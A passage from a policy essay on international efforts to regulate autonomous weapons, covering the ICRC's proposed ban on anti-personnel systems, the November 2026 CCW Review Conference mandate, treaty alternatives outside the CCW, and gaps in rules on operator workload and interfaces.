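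The United States said that day that its remaining concerns were about stating the law correctly, which it called a technical exercise. Its position had some support, since no treaty on the conduct of war requires a weapon to be "explainable". But the experts' task was to formulate elements of a possible new instrument, so a term's absence from existing law was a weak reason to leave it out.

Some of the substance seems to have survived. The July draft prohibited using a weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Türkiye was still referring to a paragraph 32, the number of that prohibition, hours before adoption. An army that cannot predict what its drones will do can hardly claim to have anticipated their effects. The text mainly lost a duty to show beforehand how the software reaches its results.

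The chair removed the paragraph on making and stockpiling and left the matter for future negotiations. He explained that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Even so, Switzerland, Brazil and Canada called that day's draft a possible "landing zone", and South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

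### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC considers even the July draft too weak to protect people, because it would mostly restate existing law. It therefore proposed adding two rules. One would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The December text had a looser version of the second rule, which restricted use to military objects within a defined perimeter, but the July draft dropped it.

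The first argument for the ban is the danger to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle without a serious risk that such a weapon would attack them. Commanders are forbidden to order that there be no survivors, and a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may have the same effect without such an order.

It also argues that once armies have the weapons, police might use them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain them, or modify them to attack particular people.

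Opponents can reply that the law already forbids attacking civilians and people who surrender, and that a ban would also cover places where civilians never go. A sentry gun on a mined and fenced border, for instance, may put few civilians at risk. Russia's claim that autonomy can reduce harm supports this view, as do Arkin's argument about frightened soldiers and Schmitt's comparison of autonomous weapons with rifles.

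These replies address the danger to civilians better than the danger to soldiers. A fence keeps farmers out, but it doesn't protect a soldier who walks up to it with his hands raised. Someone who wants to allow the gun would have to show that it recognises surrender, or require a person to approve each shot. If a person had to approve each shot, the ban would not apply unless the gun also had an autonomous mode.

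A better objection is that the line between people and objects is artificial. A drone whose target profile is a military truck may still kill the driver, who could also be wounded or trying to surrender. The proposed ban would protect a soldier on foot from the twenty drones, but not the same soldier in a vehicle. The ICRC can answer that a vehicle is easier to recognise and that a driver can get out of it, though getting out would help only if the drones' sensors detected it.

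The second proposed rule also has a drawback. A farm truck full of rockets is a military objective because of how fighters are using it, not by nature, so the drones would have to leave it alone unless a person selected it. Some rockets would get through as a result. But the drones would not need to be programmed to treat any farm truck as a target.

Enforcement would again depend on evidence about software, because the same drone can search for trucks or people. The ban could still stop companies from openly advertising such weapons and give prosecutors a clearer charge, but it would do much less to show in advance what an army's drones can do.

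### The November conference

The Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November 2026. Support for a treaty had clearly been growing, although the counts of supporting states measure slightly different commitments. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign coalition. A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Midway through the conference, the coalition's count reached 98 (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

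In a 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly also recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, so a state could vote for the resolution without opposing all military autonomy. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

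The CCW works by consensus, so large majorities could not decide the matter in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), opposition from arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the result. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties therefore agreed on another word, reported as "develop" in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* and "elaborate" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

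The new mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal status it should have (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The group may recommend a binding protocol but is not required to.

The president called this a "significant achievement" because, after more than ten years of discussion, the CCW had agreed to start work on an international instrument. He expected the talks to establish which weapons could be prohibited and which could be regulated. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said the possibility of one was "still open" and urged countries to begin work on the Monday.

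Campaigners saw the same decision as a failure. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticized it for not setting out the steps needed to adopt new rules. The ICRC regretted the decision as a missed opportunity.

The president is right that the mandate goes further than the last one, under which the experts had to produce only "elements of an instrument" and could not decide its nature. They now have to produce the instrument itself and address whether it should be binding. But the states that refused to negotiate in November can refuse a binding protocol in 2028, and none has promised not to.

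A stronger verb in the mandate might not have helped much either. In 2007 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, but four years later they still could not agree on a protocol. Under the consensus rule, any party can block the result, however the mandate is worded.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Before that failure, Norway had already started separate talks in February 2007 for states that wanted a ban on cluster munitions, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Canada had done much the same with anti-personnel mines. It brought together willing governments in October 1996, and they signed a ban in Ottawa fourteen months later. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could follow either example, or ask the General Assembly for a mandate, which needs only a majority vote.

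Such a treaty could be much stricter than anything Russia or the United States would accept. For instance, it could adopt the ICRC's two rules and require human control at every stage. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Russia told the September meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive, and it would be very unlikely to take part.

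Those treaties have still influenced some states outside them. The United States restricted its use of anti-personnel mines for years without joining the mine ban, although it later loosened the policy. But observers can recognise a mine or a cluster bomb from its remains, while a drone's wreckage may not show who or what selected the target. If the main producers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, they would therefore be harder to shame, unless the treaty also created a reliable way to investigate strikes.

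Treaty supporters could take part in the CCW's work until 2028 while drafting a text elsewhere. The prospect of a stricter rival treaty might persuade some reluctant states to compromise, or it might give them an excuse to stop cooperating in Geneva.

### Limits on operators and interfaces

Neither the American directive nor the December text limits how many weapons one person may direct. No such limit appears in Human Rights Watch's list of the main control measures in the July draft or in the chair's summary of the adopted report.

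The nearest provision in the drafts limits the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. How it would apply to the twenty drones depends on what counts as one weapon. The December text defines an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. If the drones divide the search among themselves, they are arguably one system, and a limit of five strikes would cover the whole group. If the operator gives each drone its own task, they might be twenty systems with five strikes each, or a hundred in all.

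The December text recommends that states provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", train their personnel, and reduce automation bias as much as possible. The directive is more specific about what the screen must show. Neither document includes a minimum decision time or a test of how often operators catch a bad target, so an operator could have a clear screen but only five seconds to read it.

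The drafts also barely cover overloaded operators. If the twenty drones have no autonomous mode and always need approval, they fall outside the Geneva definition, as would two hundred drones under the same operator. The ordinary law of war would still apply, but the proposed measures on interfaces, training and automation bias would not. A state could therefore avoid a future treaty's restrictions by adding an approval step that its soldiers have no time to carry out properly.

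The experts could deal with this in the next two years by extending those measures to weapons that need a person's approval. They could also recommend that states test how many targets an operator can review properly, and assign weapons accordingly. Governments could adopt such a rule without agreeing on what "meaningful" means, though armies would still have to decide how many mistakes to tolerate.
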